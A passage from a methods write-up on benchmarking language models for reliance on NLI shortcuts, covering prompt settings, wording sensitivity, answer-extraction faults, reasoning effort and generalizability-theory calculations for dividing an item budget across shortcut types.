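| Subsequence: accuracy | 62.7 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Subsequence: gap | 28.9 | 53.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Constituent: accuracy | 57.7 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.5 |
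| Constituent: gap | 35.7 | 60.0 | 26.3 | 42.9 |
| Negation | 45.4 | 43.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Position | 48.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| Style | 50.8 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 55.7 |

When the prompt contained no examples, asking models to write out their reasoning raised average accuracy on six of the seven test sets. That doesn't show that models relied less on shortcuts, because accuracy on the base set rose too. The negation gap, for instance, only shrank from about 12 points to 11.

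The three overlap gaps narrowed only because of one model, Llama 2 13B, which had answered "entailment" to nearly every subsequence item and stopped doing so when it wrote out its reasoning. Without that model, the average gaps grew slightly, from 2.9 to 4.0 points for lexical overlap, from 19.7 to 24.9 for subsequence and from 27.2 to 28.3 for constituent. Across the 24 combinations of eight models and three overlap types, reasoning raised balanced accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 12.

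The effect of reasoning can even differ between similar cues. With reasoning, GPT-4 improved from 80.0% to 94.0% on conflicting constituent items but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on conflicting subsequence items. Some of this difference may be due to chance. All of GPT-4's overlap scores with reasoning are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each score is based on only 150 items. With that many items, a score of 61.3% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

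Mistral-7B's results show why accuracy on conflicting items can be misleading without accuracy on aligned items. Reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on conflicting items for all three overlap types, by as much as 17.5 points for constituent items. But it raised accuracy on aligned items by more than 22 points for each type, so balanced accuracy improved on all three. Without reasoning, the model had tended to answer "neutral", which counts as correct on every conflicting item.

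Few-shot prompts with ordinary examples scored higher than zero-shot prompts on five of the seven test sets, so the claim that they generally do worse is wrong for average accuracy. But the examples also widened every overlap gap by more than 24 points. On lexical overlap, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on conflicting items and rose from 69.5% to 93.3% on aligned items.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples in the prompt. The labels may be one source. The three examples were drawn at random from MultiNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, so a draw contains one of each only 22% of the time. A model might favour whichever label appears most often. A builder can check this by giving every prompt one example of each label, varying the order of the examples, and repeating the test with several sets of examples.

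Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo by giving it examples from the shortcut sets themselves. In cells with two numbers, the first is accuracy on aligned items and the second is accuracy on conflicting items.

| Test set | Zero-shot | MultiNLI examples | Shortcut-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 69.5 / 83.8 | 93.3 / 38.7 | 86.3 / 90.3 |
| – balanced | 76.7 | 66.0 | 88.3 |
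| Subsequence | 58.6 / 58.3 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 |
| – balanced | 58.5 | 57.3 | 69.0 |
| Constituent | 67.5 / 40.2 | 96.7 / 9.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 |
| – balanced | 53.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 |
| Negation | 39.8 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Position | 43.3 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| Style | 51.5 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The paper describes the results with these examples as "still worse than zero-shot", but they are better on all six sets. On lexical overlap, for example, balanced accuracy is (86.3 + 90.3) / 2 = 88.3% with the examples and (69.5 + 83.8) / 2 = 76.7% without them. The description is correct only for the conflicting subsequence and constituent items, where accuracy fell by 2.0 and 5.2 points. Accuracy on the aligned items in those two sets rose by 23.1 and 14.8 points.

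These scores don't show that the model has stopped relying on shortcuts in general, because the examples in the prompt may share sentence patterns with the test items. This kind of prompt tests how well a model can learn to avoid a shortcut from a few examples, which is useful to know but should be a separate setting.

### How sensitive models are to wording

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies of this effect, including one of 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking, and another in which Llama 2 70B's scores with its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

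Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models as well. They changed six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways that should not affect the correct answers, and ran GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Qwen 3 models and three Llama 3 models. The table shows the average number of points that four of the models lost across the benchmarks under the most harmful change of each kind. The prompts contained no examples.

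| Kind of change | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, missing function words, extra spaces (two kinds), merged words, split words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added text | a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
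| Paraphrase | new vocabulary, new syntax, free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Adding quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of about half its score. This was the largest fall outside the programming test, and it is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21%. Falls were larger on the programming test, where word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the damaged words into their code, which then failed to run.

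A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though many of these shifts were small. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. With no examples in the prompt, the average correlation between the rankings before and after a change was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks.

A suite's builder wouldn't consider using most of these changes, such as putting five quotation marks around a question. The paraphrases are closest to wordings a builder might use, and they lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by less than 1.3 points. That may be an underestimate, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and other models may do better on its prose. The paraphrases also reword the question rather than the instructions, so the results are only a rough guide to the spread to expect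 in a shortcut suite.

#### Splitting the variance

An item can be hard however a prompt presents it, or a model can get it right with some wordings and wrong with others. To separate these cases, Romanou and colleagues record each answer as 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), for every item under every change, and split the variance of these numbers:

total variance = variance of the items' averages + average variance within an item

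They call the second term the prompt part. Their *brittleness score* is the prompt part divided by the total variance. To score a model, they sum the prompt part and the total variance separately over all benchmarks, then divide.

A small made-up example shows how this works.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
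| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

1. Half of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. The items' averages differ from 0.5 by 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The mean of the squares is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125, which is the item part.
3. Items A and D don't vary between wordings. Items B and C each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the prompt part is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125.
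4. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25 = 50%.

Whether the model answers correctly depends on the wording for half of the items, but comparing only the four accuracies would hide this because they are all the same. A suite should therefore report both the spread of accuracy across wordings and how often individual answers change. The spread matters more when the aim is to compare models' overall accuracy, because changes on individual items can cancel out. How many wordings are worth running also depends on how much the wording changes overall accuracy and how much it changes individual answers.

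On the real data, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages are hard to compare across models because they depend on accuracy. Suppose we add 96 items to the example, none of them affected by wording. If the model gets all 96 right, total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and the prompt part is 0.005, which gives a brittleness score of 26%. If it gets 48 right and 48 wrong, total variance is 0.25 and the score is 2%. Wording affects two of the 100 items in both cases, so it is better to publish the prompt part alongside the score. The score also depends on which wording changes are tested, since harsher ones will raise it.

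#### Chance and changes of meaning

Chance can also look like sensitivity to wording. A model that guessed at random on items B and C could have produced the table above. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they can't separate chance from sensitivity to wording, and they treat the prompt part as an upper limit on the effect of their changes.

Running each prompt twice would give an estimate of the variance due to chance, which is half the share of cells in which the two runs disagree. If they disagreed in 2 of the 16 cells, the estimate would be (2/16) / 2 = 0.0625, half the variance attributed to wording in the single run.

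The other possibility is that a change alters the question. The researchers used GPT-5 to check 2,400 items with the four riskiest changes, namely typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. It classed 99.8% as still containing everything needed to reach the correct answer. The failures included split phrases such as "greater than". But GPT-5's judgements differed from those of human annotators in 6% of comparable cases. Since GPT-5 flagged almost no items as damaged, the annotators had probably flagged about 6%, so the true rate of damaged items may be well above 0.2%.

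### Faults in reading the answers

A suite usually uses a script to find the answer in each response. If the script recognises only some ways of stating an answer, a model will look sensitive to prompt wording whenever a prompt leads it to state its answer in a way the script misses.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the marking method explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and marked the answers both automatically and with a second model that compared each response with the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's scores under automatic marking ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation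 between templates rose from 0.30 with automatic marking to 0.92 with the judge.

Part of that contrast comes from how answers were scored, not from recognising phrases. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the automatic method compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option and did not use written responses. Either method can give the higher score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% when a script read its written answers. Qwen 3.6 35B scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively.

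The objection is better supported where both methods read text. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a script that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen 3 32B on MMLU when a script read the answers, but lost when a model or people read them.

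Even with careful marking, though, whether a model gets a question right can depend on the template. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The averages stayed stable because many of these changes cancelled out, as in the made-up table.

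The objection also applies to Brittlebench, because its script reads an answer only if the model puts the letter inside answer tags. With both examples and added quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, while guessing would score roughly 20–25%. Misunderstanding the questions is unlikely to produce a score that low, so many of the model's responses probably contained no readable answer.

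#### How such faults can imitate a shortcut

In a shortcut suite, a script that misreads a model's answers can create or hide a performance gap. Suppose a model writes that the shared words might suggest entailment, but that the correct answer is "neutral". A script that takes the first label it finds will record "entailment", the same mistake a model relying on the overlap shortcut would make. Berriche and colleagues found a script that took the first option letter in an explanation as the answer, which left one model 48 points behind the others.

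The opposite can happen on HANS items. If the script treats everything except "entailment" as "not entailed", an empty response is scored as correct on every conflicting item.

The share of answers that a script can't read also differs widely between models and tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a script couldn't read 5.2% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to an easy science test, but 47.4% of its answers to MMLU-Pro. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate never exceeded 3.6% on any of the six multiple-choice tests. Builders should therefore publish the share of unreadable answers for every model and setting, with separate figures for aligned and conflicting items.

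Researchers disagree about how to score unreadable answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, which makes little difference there because a hand check of 500 responses found that only 1.3% were unreadable. When unreadable answers are common, leaving them out can badly distort the score. On one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined, Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, but its official score was 100% because both were correct. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong, arguing that following the requested format is part of the skill. This seems the better choice for a suite's accuracy scores, but an unreadable answer should never count as choosing the label that the cue suggests.

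Combining pattern matching with a language model works well for extracting the answer from a response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) searches each response for five common patterns, then asks GPT-4o-mini to identify the chosen letter, and uses the pattern match if the model returns nothing. The suite's builders should check a few hundred results by hand, because models used as judges can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose between responses to ten questions. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the preferred response for two questions with one model and three with the other. The sample is tiny, though, and identifying which of three labels a response gives is much easier than judging which response is better.

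### Updating the settings for models that reason by default

Many current models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so leaving out "Let's think step by step" no longer prevents reasoning. The nearest equivalent is to change the *reasoning effort*, if the provider allows it.

Whether a model reasons before answering can matter more than the prompt's wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three different prompts. One was minimal, one described an expert and a method for eliminating options, and one told the model to answer with a single letter. None of the models showed a significant overall difference between the prompts. Turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. However, scores this close to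 100% leave little room for prompts to matter. Two small models scored around 60%, but their results were too variable to rule out differences of a few points.

Averaging over wordings is still necessary when a model reasons before answering. Romanou and colleagues found that three kinds of word-level damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.38 points when they asked it to write out its reasoning, and by 2.79 points when they didn't.

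Comparing models without accounting for how much reasoning each was allowed can be misleading. On the unaltered questions in Brittlebench, Qwen 3 32B outscored GPT-5 by 81.5% to 74.0%. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, while the Qwen model could write up to 32,768 tokens before answering.

For these models, a suite could replace the four original settings with three: the lowest available reasoning effort, the default effort, and the default effort with examples. One provider's "low" may involve far more reasoning than another's, so builders should also record how many tokens each model used. The original four settings still make sense for models that don't reason by default.

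Solved examples need their own setting because they can harm reasoning models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five small and medium-sized open models worked solutions to problems similar to each test problem. On a hard mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied the example's steps, which is itself a kind of shortcut. Examples can still help *base models*, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for one such model, found that longer worked examples generally raised scores on mathematics problems, but it used no examples on harder problems because they can limit how long a model reasons.

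Technical limits chosen for older models can reduce a reasoning model's score to nearly zero. One benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen 3.6 produced a line break before giving an answer, and removing the rule raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, fewer than the provider's minimum, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The scoring script counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Sampling settings can also affect scores, and one model's scores differed by 40 points between the settings in a paper and those in its published code.

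When the researchers applied one consistent procedure to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The audit covers only cybersecurity, but a token limit can cut off an answer on any subject. A suite should therefore fix the following choices and publish them with its results.

| Choice | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version and the dates of the test |
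| Reasoning effort | level, and average tokens used per answer |
| Token limit and stopping rules | the values, and the share of responses cut off |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the question) | full text, or a statement that there was none |
| Sampling | temperature and related values, and the number of runs per prompt |
| Examples | full text, labels and order |
| Answer extraction | the code, any judge model with its prompt, and the share of unreadable answers |

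The results apply to the model as tested, usually through an API. The company's own chatbot may use a different system prompt or effort level, so anyone interested in what the chatbot's users experience should run at least part of the suite there.

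## Dividing a budget between more shortcut types and more tests of each

With a budget of 3,000 items, a builder could spend them all on one shortcut type, or test six types with 500 items each or thirty types with 100 each. Testing more types gives a better idea of how a model handles shortcuts in general, but makes the result for each type less precise. To choose between these options, the builder can use *generalizability theory*, a branch of educational measurement, to estimate where the variation in scores comes from.

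### Separating the sources of error

Older test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single random error. Generalizability theory divides the error by source. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) explains this with a writing test in which raters mark each person's answers to several essay prompts. The prompts and the raters are the *facets* of the test. Each facet has a *universe*, the full set of prompts or raters the tester would accept. The tester wants to know each person's average score over all acceptable prompts and raters.

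The method starts with a *G study* (G for generalizability), which estimates how much variance each source contributes. A *D study* (D for decision) then predicts how much error a test would have with any given number of prompts and raters. It does this by dividing each variance component by the number of conditions that the score averages over.

In Brennan's invented data, the variance between persons is 0.25. The person-by-prompt variance, which reflects differences in which prompts each person does relatively well on, is 0.15. The person-by-rater variance is 0.04, and the remaining variance is 0.12. With three prompts and two raters, the error variance is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. The share of score variance that comes from real differences between persons is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. This share is the *generalizability coefficient*, a measure of reliability. Doubling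 the prompts would raise it to 0.82, while doubling the raters would raise it to only 0.78.

That calculation leaves out how hard each prompt is and how strict each rater is, because these affect every model equally and cancel out in comparisons. Brennan calls the result *relative* error. *Absolute* error includes them, and it matters when readers care about the score itself or compare models that answered different items.

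In a shortcut suite, models take the place of persons, and the facets are shortcut types, items and wordings. Suppose a model's overall score is its average over *t* types, *i* items per type and *p* wordings, and every model answers the same items. If one model is unusually weak on negation and another on overlap, each model's score on a type will deviate from what its overall level and the type's difficulty would predict. Averaging over *t* independent deviations divides their variance by *t*. The same reasoning applies to the other sources, so the variance of the relative error is

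model-by-type variance / *t*
+ model-by-item variance / (*t* × *i*)
+ model-by-wording variance / *p*
+ model-by-type-by-wording variance / (*t* × *p*)
+ remaining variance / (*t* × *i* × *p*)

The last two terms are usually small. The formula assumes that the builder asks every item in every wording, which takes *t* × *i* × *p* calls per model. If each item appears in only one wording, the remaining variance is included in the item variance and the number of calls falls to *t* × *i*.

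### An example with assumed numbers

The following numbers are assumptions to show how the formula works. Model-by-type variance is 0.0025, so a model's score on a type typically deviates by 5 percentage points. Item-level variance is 0.15. This is lower than the variance of single answers from a model that is right 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), because some of that variance comes from items that are hard for every model and cancels out. Each model gets 3,000 calls, one per item.

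For six types with 500 items each, the error variance is 0.0025/6 + 0.15/3,000 = 0.00047. Its square root is the standard error, 2.2 points. The last two columns of the table add a model-by-wording variance of 0.0004, so a particular wording typically raises or lowers a model's score by 2 points relative to other models.

| Design | Error for one type | Overall error, ignoring wording | Overall, one wording | Overall, four wordings |
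|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 type, 3,000 items | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 types, 500 items each | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 30 types, 100 items each | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Splitting a fixed budget across thirty shortcut types instead of one cuts the overall error by three quarters, but makes the result for each type more than five times less precise.

With a single wording, the error cannot fall below 2 points, however many items or types are added. With six types and one wording, using ten times as many items would reduce the error only from 2.94 to 2.87 points. Spreading four wordings over the original 3,000 items would reduce it to 2.4 points without any extra calls.

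*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024), a study of HELM, supports spreading prompts in this way. HELM is a large collection of language-model tests that gives each question three times, with a different set of solved examples each time. The paper reports that, for the same number of calls, scores were more reliable when each call used a randomly chosen question and set of examples. The drawback is that a builder can no longer see whether the answer to a particular question changes with the prompt.

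The formula also suggests that Shortcut Suite has more items per type than are needed for its overall averages. Under the same assumptions and ignoring wording, cutting its 3,000 items per type to 300 would raise the overall error only from 2.1 to 2.2 points. The error for a single type would rise from 0.7 to 2.2 points, so the large sets are useful mainly for studying individual types.

Types that duplicate each other add less breadth than the same number of independent types. If the three overlap types in Shortcut Suite had identical deviations, an equal average over the six types would have as much type-related error as an average over three independent types. Merging the overlap types into one before averaging would reduce that error to the level of four independent types.

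### Whether the types stand for a wider population

The advantage of testing more shortcut types depends on treating the types as a sample. If a builder wants to know how a model handles shortcuts in general, the six types in a suite represent many others, and a different six might give another result. But a company might care only about six cues it has found in its own data. If it tests all six, the choice of types adds no uncertainty, and model-by-type variance is part of what the company wants to measure rather than error.

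In the example, the type-related part of the error then disappears. Any design that divides 3,000 items evenly among the listed types has an overall error of 0.7 points, ignoring the effect of wording. Adding types outside the list would take items away from the types that matter, so it is better to use more tests of each listed type.

Brennan describes the same change for a tester who plans to use the same three essay prompts every time. The person-by-prompt variance then counts as part of the quantity of interest instead of as error, and the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 although the data are unchanged. But the tester can't infer how people would do on other prompts. Similarly, a builder who uses the smaller error should report results for "these six cues" and avoid the phrase "robustness to shortcuts".

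A middle case arises when the wider population of shortcut types is small. Suppose only ten types exist and a builder tests six, chosen at random. The standard correction for sampling from a finite population multiplies the type-related part of the error variance by 1 − 6/10. With the assumed numbers, the overall error falls from 2.2 to 1.5 points. Testing every type on a complete list would remove this part of the variance, but the ten types surveyed by Song and colleagues are hardly a complete list, since researchers keep finding new cues.

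The types in a real suite are also not a random sample, because researchers choose cues they have noticed and know how to test. Subtler cues may affect models differently. The formula can't correct for this, so it makes adding types look somewhat more useful than it is, especially if the new types all resemble the old ones.

### What depth has to include

BERT's results on HANS showed that a score on one sentence pattern may not hold for other patterns of the same shortcut type, even if the score is based on many items. Testing a type in depth therefore requires several sentence patterns, and preferably several cue strengths and more than one task.

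Constructions add another term to the formula: model-by-construction variance divided by the total number of constructions. Suppose this variance is 0.01, so that a model typically deviates by 10 points on a particular construction. With six types, each tested with one construction of 500 items, the overall error is then 4.6 points, compared with 2.2 without this term. Using ten constructions of 50 items per type reduces the error to 2.5 points. The error for a single type falls further, from 10.1 points with one construction to 3.6 with ten.

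A builder with one construction per type can't detect this problem in the results. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls it "the problem of one". With a single essay prompt, a tester can't separate people's writing ability from how well that prompt suited them. With two raters and the figures from Brennan's earlier example, the coefficient would appear to be 0.83, but its true value for essays in general would be 0.52.

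Repeating the study doesn't help if each repetition also uses only one prompt. Brennan suggests adding a study, which can be smaller, in which the same people answer at least two prompts. The builder of a shortcut suite could similarly write a second construction for each shortcut type and run it with perhaps 50 items. If scores shift between the two constructions by very different amounts from model to model, the original set was partly measuring a quirk of its construction.

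The same applies to tasks, since negation clauses lowered GPT-4's accuracy far more in NLI than in sentiment analysis.

### The cost of a new type

If types cost nothing to add, the formula would recommend 3,000 types with one item each. In practice, each new type needs evidence that the cue exists, several constructions, control items and a check of the labels by people. A builder can account for this by estimating two costs: *F*, the fixed cost of adding a type, and *c*, the cost of each item, including running all the models on it. The number of items per type that minimises the overall error for a given budget is

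*i* = √[(item-level variance / model-by-type variance) × (*F* / *c*)]

For example, suppose a new type costs $2,000 to develop and check, and each item costs $0.50. With the variances assumed above, the best number of items per type is √(60 × 4,000), or about 490. A budget of $13,500 would then pay for six types with 500 items each and give an error of 2.2 points. Spending the same money on three types would allow 5,000 items each, but the error would be 2.9 points. Thirty types would cost $60,000 to develop and check, not counting the items.

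A shortcut type with unreliable labels is a poor use of the budget, even if it is cheap to add. The false statement about history in Shortcut Suite's negation set made at least an estimated 5.6% of the labels wrong, and adding more items doesn't reduce such errors. It makes sense to postpone a new type until there is enough money to check its labels.

### How much results vary between types

*Efficient Benchmarking* offers the closest evidence on whether types or individual test items matter more. It analyses the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, such as question answering, which contain about 65,000 examples. To simulate other versions of HELM, the researchers repeatedly sampled scenarios or individual examples and recalculated the models' ranking.

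*Efficient Benchmarking* found that changing the scenarios often altered the ranking of models, and sometimes the winner, while changing the examples made little difference. A tenth of the examples produced nearly the same order, and even a 400th placed models in roughly the right groups. The paper therefore recommends saving money by cutting examples rather than scenarios.

The resampling assumes that HELM's designers could have chosen other scenarios that were just as suitable. As the paper acknowledges, this assumption would make less sense for a benchmark that covered every known capability or followed a theory. Scenarios such as summarisation and question answering may also differ more from each other than two shortcut types based on the same NLI items do, so adding shortcut types may help a shortcut suite less than adding scenarios helps HELM.

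Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, they analysed nine benchmarks that cover areas such as web browsing, programming and customer service. They estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using only one, would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75.

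Hardy and colleagues also calculated that adding unlimited similar tasks to a single benchmark would raise its reliability by less than 0.10, and on one web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. The main limit on reliability was the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Some models did relatively better with one scaffold than another, and each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. In a shortcut suite, the prompt setting could have a similar effect.

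Breadth also saved money. Running the full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, whereas running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give an estimated reliability of 0.71. But the calculation assumes that adding a benchmark has no set-up cost and that each new one is about as informative as the others. These benchmarks already existed, but someone who has to write new shortcut tests can't safely assume either.

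Reliability can remain very uncertain when many answers come from only a few types. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not decide whether a company releases a model.

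The problem is older than language models. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter report in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that reliably measuring schoolchildren's achievement in mathematics and science, or job performance in the military, takes a large number of tasks.

#### A rough estimate from Shortcut Suite

Yuan and colleagues' results outside the main NLI test allow a rough estimate for shortcuts. They give eight models' drops in accuracy in three tests: negation in NLI, negation in sentiment analysis, and overlap in paraphrase identification. A simple calculation can show whether some models are more affected by shortcuts overall:

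1. Average the three drops for each model. The averages range from 5.2 points for Mistral-7B to 18.8 for Gemini-Pro, and their standard deviation is 4.3.
2. Remove each model's average and each test's average from the individual drops. The deviations that remain have a standard deviation of 8.4 points.
3. Divide this by √3, because each model's average covers three tests. Deviations of this size would by themselves give the averages a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

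The models' averages therefore differ no more than they would if every model were equally prone to shortcuts overall. Gemini-Pro's large average drop may be due to the choice of tests and may be a poor guide to how it would do on others.

The deviations correspond to a variance of 0.0070, almost three times the 0.0025 assumed in the example. A higher variance strengthens the case for testing more shortcut types rather than running more tests of each. But the estimate comes from three tests that differ in task and number of labels as well as cue, so part of the variance is unrelated to shortcuts. Chance differences between items also add a little to it.

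### Error from wordings, judges and repeated runs

The largest source of error depends on the benchmark and on how it scores answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much each source contributes for MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions with known answers, and for AILuminate, where other models judge whether responses are safe. The percentages are shares of the error variance in the average score. The last row combines several effects of wording for MMLU but covers only the overall effect of wording for AILuminate.

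| Source | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in the same category | 72.2% | 20.8% |
| Differences between judges | no judge | 43.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | no judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording | 2.7% | under 0.5% |

On MMLU, adding questions is the obvious way to improve the estimate of an average score. The 72.2% doesn't mean that it is also the best way to compare models, because these shares describe absolute error, and much of the variation between questions cancels out when two models answer the same ones. Differences in which questions each model finds hard accounted for 10.5%.

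Wording had little effect on MMLU partly because the estimate averages over four wordings, whose accuracies ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The much larger figure that Romanou and colleagues report in Brittlebench is for changes in individual answers, many of which cancel out in an average. Messing also tried a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%, so a builder should fix such faults before estimating variances.

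Messing then compared ways to use a limited number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the approach based on estimated variances. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out and extra calls became useless. The variance-based approach used those extra calls to test new wordings and, with larger budgets, had about half the error.

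Repeated runs can also make a test look more reliable than it is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of learners' English. Repeated ratings from the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a typical agreement score of 0.93. But the generalizability coefficient was 0.74 when differences between models and prompts were counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls split between two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

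#### Why more items can't make up for a single judge

A suite that checks answers against fixed labels doesn't need a judge for accuracy. It does need one to decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a cue. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that using a single judge limits reliability however many items there are. With endless items, the generalizability coefficient approaches

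variance between models / (variance between models + model-by-judge variance)

A judge that tends to favour one model's style can do so on every item, so averaging over items doesn't remove the bias. Anand measured this with 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) and nine judges scoring responses from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the coefficient's limit was 0.600. Reaching 0.8 with 30 items would take 25 judges.

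The limit depends on the choice of judges. Three of the nine judges were a deliberately weak model, an old model and a duplicate of another judge, included to study how judges differ. Without them, the limit for MT-Bench was 0.798 and five judges were enough. For the other three sets of items, the limit ranged from 0.829 to 0.929, so a single current judge can be adequate.

The scoring method can matter more than the number of judges. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing Anand's general scoring instructions with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798. In a smaller experiment, asking judges to pick the better of two responses raised it to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

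The same arithmetic applies to a suite with a single shortcut type, where model-by-type variance takes the place of model-by-judge variance. Suppose models' overall scores have a variance of 0.0025, equal to the model-by-type variance assumed in the example. With one type, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5, however many items the suite has. With six types the limit is 0.86, and with thirty it is 0.97.

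### Running a pilot before fixing the design

The variances in the example are assumptions, and real ones will differ between suites. A small pilot can estimate them before the builder pays for the full set of items:

1. Decide whether the results should cover only the listed types or shortcuts more generally, and whether readers will compare models or interpret the scores themselves.
2. Give every model the same items in every wording. Six types with two constructions each, 20 items per construction and three wordings require 720 calls per model.
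3. Repeat some of the calls to estimate how much answers vary by chance.
4. Estimate the variance components with a mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method. Messing and Kishore both used the free R package lme4.
5. Calculate the expected error for each design the budget allows, including the cost of new types.
6. In the main run, use each item once and spread the wordings evenly over the items within each type.

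If the suite uses judges, the pilot should also include several. In Messing's safety test, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design Messing considered cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

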